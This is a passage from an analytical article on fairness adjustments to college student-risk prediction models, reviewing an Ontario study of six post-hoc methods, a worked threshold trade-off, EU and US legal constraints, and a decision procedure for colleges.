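Reweighting barely reduced the gaps with a random forest but did somewhat better with linear models. The researchers infer that a shortage of successful minority students in the training data was not a main cause of the gaps, which fits the results of the balancing experiments in Virginia. The disparate impact remover helped more, particularly for Black students. Exponentiated gradient reduction worked best and narrowed the gaps on all four fairness measures. None of the methods eliminated the gaps, and they usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

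Unlike the other methods, the meta-fair classifier raised accuracy, by 10 to 17 points over a baseline of 77%. A fairness limit restricts the choice of model, so it should normally lower accuracy somewhat, and the article does not explain the gain. An evaluator would first check whether information about the test students' results had leaked into the training. Until someone explains the gain, it is a poor reason to choose the method.

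The software also required the researchers to use only two groups for the correction, with White and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other. With this grouping, exponentiated gradient reduction helped Hispanic students more than Black students.

All four fairness measures compare either the share of favourable predictions or the error rates, so a difference in student failure rates between groups would be enough to produce gaps. The study did not report whether a given corrected score still meant the same risk in each group. Adjusting the model to predict success more often for Black and Hispanic students may also stop it from flagging some who need tutoring.

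### Six adjustments to a finished model in Ontario

In a study published in September 2026, McConvey and colleagues tested how much fairness a college can achieve when it can change only how it uses a vendor's scores. They used 168,550 first-semester records from a public college in Ontario, 97,599 from domestic students and 70,951 from international students. "Failure" means not finishing the programme in the permitted time, so students who transferred elsewhere count as failures.

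They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as a black box. They trained it on half the records, used a quarter to calibrate the scores and set up the adjustments, and tested everything on the remaining 42,138 students. The replica's AUC was 0.86.

The researchers calibrated domestic and international students' scores separately, which lowered the number of flags in both groups but widened the gap in recall between them. Recall fell from 63% to 56% for domestic students and from 59% to 44% for international students. The paper says the gap widened "slightly", but by its own figures it tripled, from 4 to 12.5 points.

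The researchers then applied six published methods to the calibrated scores, adapting most of them to work without access to the model:

- GetFair searches for one new threshold for everybody that balances accuracy against equal shares of flags.
- Decoupled classifiers fit a small extra model to each group's scores.
- Reject option changes only the uncertain predictions. Students from the "deprived" group with scores near the threshold lose their flags, and other students near the threshold gain one.
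- Modification with bias scores reverses predictions that seem to depend most on group membership.
- Bias mitigation builds a stand-in model, checks how its prediction would change if a student belonged to the other group, and corrects the predictions that change most.
- Group-balanced conformal prediction gives each group its own threshold so that the same share of every group is flagged, here one half.

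These are the results for domestic and international students, converted so that a flag is the positive prediction:

| Adjustment | Domestic: flagged | Domestic: recall | International: flagged | International: recall | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 8% | 44% | 0 |
| GetFair | 21% | 50% | 8% | 44% | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24% | 56% | 8% | 44% | 0 |
| Reject option | 29% | 62% | 8% | 42% | 1,141 |
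| Modification with bias scores | 24% | 56% | 9% | 45% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | 24% | 56% | 4% | 23% | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 53% | 84% | 56% | 91% | 15,485 |

No method gave consistently better results across age, gender and residency. Several hardly changed the results, and those that changed them a lot mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another.

Two methods, reject option and bias mitigation, widened the gap they were meant to close because, as implemented here, both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Both methods then predicted success for even more international students. Bias mitigation removed 706 flags, all from international students, and the published rates imply that about 580 of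 those students went on to fail. The paper calls these corrections favourable because they predict success, but they were unfavourable to students who needed an adviser's call.

McConvey and colleagues reran both methods with a different rule, which treated the group with more flags as disadvantaged. Reject option then raised recall for international students from 44% to 54% and lowered it for domestic students from 56% to 50%. Bias mitigation had no effect because its procedure could not correct a majority group. The researchers warn that the new rule is also a guess, since a high share of flags doesn't show that a group is badly treated.

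The results for women and men show that a fairness score can improve while the predictions get worse. Modification with bias scores cut the gap in false-alarm rates between women and men from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but it did so by withdrawing most of the flags. Recall fell from 44% to 16% for women and from 59% to 27% for men, and about 3,400 of the 4,842 students whose predictions changed had failed. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for this situation, in which the numbers on a college's dashboard converge while students are no better off, or are worse off.

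Group-balanced conformal prediction achieved nearly equal shares of flags, but advisers would have had to contact half the students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, that is 100 students per adviser in the first weeks of term. The researchers chose the target of one half. With a target near the original 18%, the method would have kept the workload the same and moved flags from domestic to international students. The overload therefore came from the chosen target, and the study does not show how the method performs at a workload the college could manage.

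The model performed badly on the 42 test students of unknown gender, both before and after adjustment. Before adjustment, it wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 who succeeded, or 33%, compared with 3% of successful women and 7% of successful men. Three methods each removed one of these false alarms but missed one to three more of the 24 students who failed. Modification with bias scores removed all six but missed 16 of the 24 instead of 7. The other two methods changed nothing.

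McConvey and colleagues conclude that no method served this group better. That is a fair conclusion about false alarms, though the original model also caught 17 of the group's 24 failing students, a higher share than it caught among women or men. The group had only 18 successful students, so the interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 12% to 57%. The category also mixes non-binary students with those who declined to answer and those whose data were missing, so even with a precise figure the college could not tell which students it was serving badly or why.

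The exact rates apply only to this replica and will differ for a real vendor's model. The mistake about group size could happen anywhere, because a college that sees only the corrected flags can't easily notice it. Comparing recall and false alarms before and after any adjustment would reveal it.

### Moving a threshold when places are fixed

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the simplest adjustment a college can make without the vendor, and the Ontario data contain enough detail to work through an example. Suppose the college wants to identify the same share of failing students among domestic and international students, but has only about 7,440 advising places, the number the current model fills in the test data.

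Reject option relabelled every student with a risk score between 0.4 and 0.6, so its published rates show roughly how many students were in that range and how many of them failed. About 640 international students scored between 0.4 and 0.5, just under the threshold. Lowering the international threshold to 0.4 flags them all. To offset this, the college has to remove 640 flags from domestic students, and the obvious candidates are among the 940 or so who scored just above 0.5. Removing those flags means raising the domestic threshold to about 0.57.

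| | Domestic, before | Domestic, after | International, before | International, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Flags | 5,950 | 5,310 | 1,490 | 2,130 |
| Failing students caught | 4,680 | 4,340 | 1,200 | 1,480 |
| False alarms | 1,270 | 970 | 290 | 650 |
| Recall | 56% | 52% | 44% | 54% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 6% | 2% | 4% |

These approximate counts are based on the assumption that the domestic students who lose their flags fail as often as others with scores between 0.5 and 0.6. The gap in recall shrinks from 12 points to about 2 and reverses, so recall is now higher for international students. The college catches 280 more failing international students and 340 fewer failing domestic ones, a net loss of 60 out of nearly 5,900.

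That is a small drawback for nearly equal recall. But 54% of the domestic students who lose a flag would have failed, compared with 44% of the international students who gain one. An international student with a predicted risk of 0.42 gets a call, while a domestic student with a risk of 0.55 does not. The scores seem to mean about the same in both groups, since about 42% of domestic and 44% of international students with scores between 0.4 and 0.5 failed. So the change doesn't correct a fault in the model, and the college would need another reason for it, such as evidence that an adviser's call helps international students more.

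If the college had about 1,700 more places, it could lower the threshold to 0.4 for everyone. This would identify about 730 more failing students and raise recall to about 62% for domestic students and 54% for international students, and every student already flagged would stay flagged. McConvey and colleagues cite research that finds expanding help can do more good than targeting it better.

### What the law allows

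The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems used in education as high-risk, including those that decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education a person should receive. Their training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. These rules clearly cover a model that decides who may enter a course, but it is less certain that they cover one that only prompts an adviser to send an email.

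These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments move the start date to 2 December 2027 for educational systems. A college should confirm the date with its lawyers before planning around it.

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and Title IX forbids sex discrimination in federally funded education. The Constitution's equal protection clause also binds public colleges. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. A court would probably apply its strictest test to a separate threshold for each race, even though that case was not about tutoring, because such thresholds treat two students with the same score differently because of their race. Thresholds that differ by sex face a somewhat easier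 test but still need a very strong justification.

Using race or sex as a predictor raises similar questions. Measuring recall and calibration for each group is much safer, because it doesn't change how anyone is treated. First-generation status is not a protected category in federal law, and federal TRIO programmes already use it to determine eligibility for support. According to McConvey and colleagues, Canadian law gives colleges more freedom by permitting the use of demographic data to promote equity.

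### A decision procedure

A college can decide in this order:

1. Write down what a flag will do. The same model may be acceptable for offering tutoring and unacceptable for refusing a place.
2. Compare the model with something simpler, such as contacting every student below a certain GPA. If the model does no better at the same number of flags, the college doesn't need it.
3. Count the failing students in each group of the test data and calculate the intervals. Decide beforehand how large a gap would be unacceptable, then check whether the data can rule it out.
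4. Compare the groups' failure rates at the same risk score, mainly near the threshold. If they match, keep one threshold. If they don't, look for the cause and retest the corrected model on new students.
5. Compare recall and false alarms with the failure rates, and estimate how many students in each group will bear each error.
6. Choose one of the four decisions below, for each use separately.

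| Decision | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Use | The model beats a simpler rule, scores mean about the same in every group, the intervals rule out an unacceptable gap, and a flag brings help |
| Use with limits | A flag brings help and a false alarm costs little, but the model has a known fault or a group is too small to judge. Help stays open to students without a flag, and advisers know whom the model tends to miss |
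| Collect more data first | The intervals include an unacceptable gap and a wrong prediction would be costly, or many students have no group label |
| Do not use | The model does no better than a simpler rule, the college cannot test it, or it would exclude many students who would have succeeded |

A college that buys its model should ask for the raw risk scores before signing, because it cannot complete the fourth step without them. McConvey and colleagues also recommend contract terms that require the vendor to describe the training data, allow regular audits, and give the college the right to have the model retrained when its student body changes.

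The college has to repeat the test after it starts using the model, and the new results will be harder to interpret. If tutoring works, some flagged students will pass because of it and look like false alarms. The Ontario data may already have this problem, because the college had run support programmes for years without records of who took part. If the college records every flag, every offer of help and who accepted it, a later evaluator can compare flagged students who got help with those who didn't, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

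Whether to use the Ontario replica depends on the purpose. For advising, a college with these figures could reasonably use one threshold for domestic and international students. It should limit its reliance on the model for older students, because the model misses two-thirds of those over 35 who fail, and give them a way to get help without being flagged. It cannot yet assess the model for first-generation students, because more than half of the records lack that status, and should start by asking students whether they are first-generation. It should not use the model to refuse anyone a place, since about one in five flagged students would have finished the programme.
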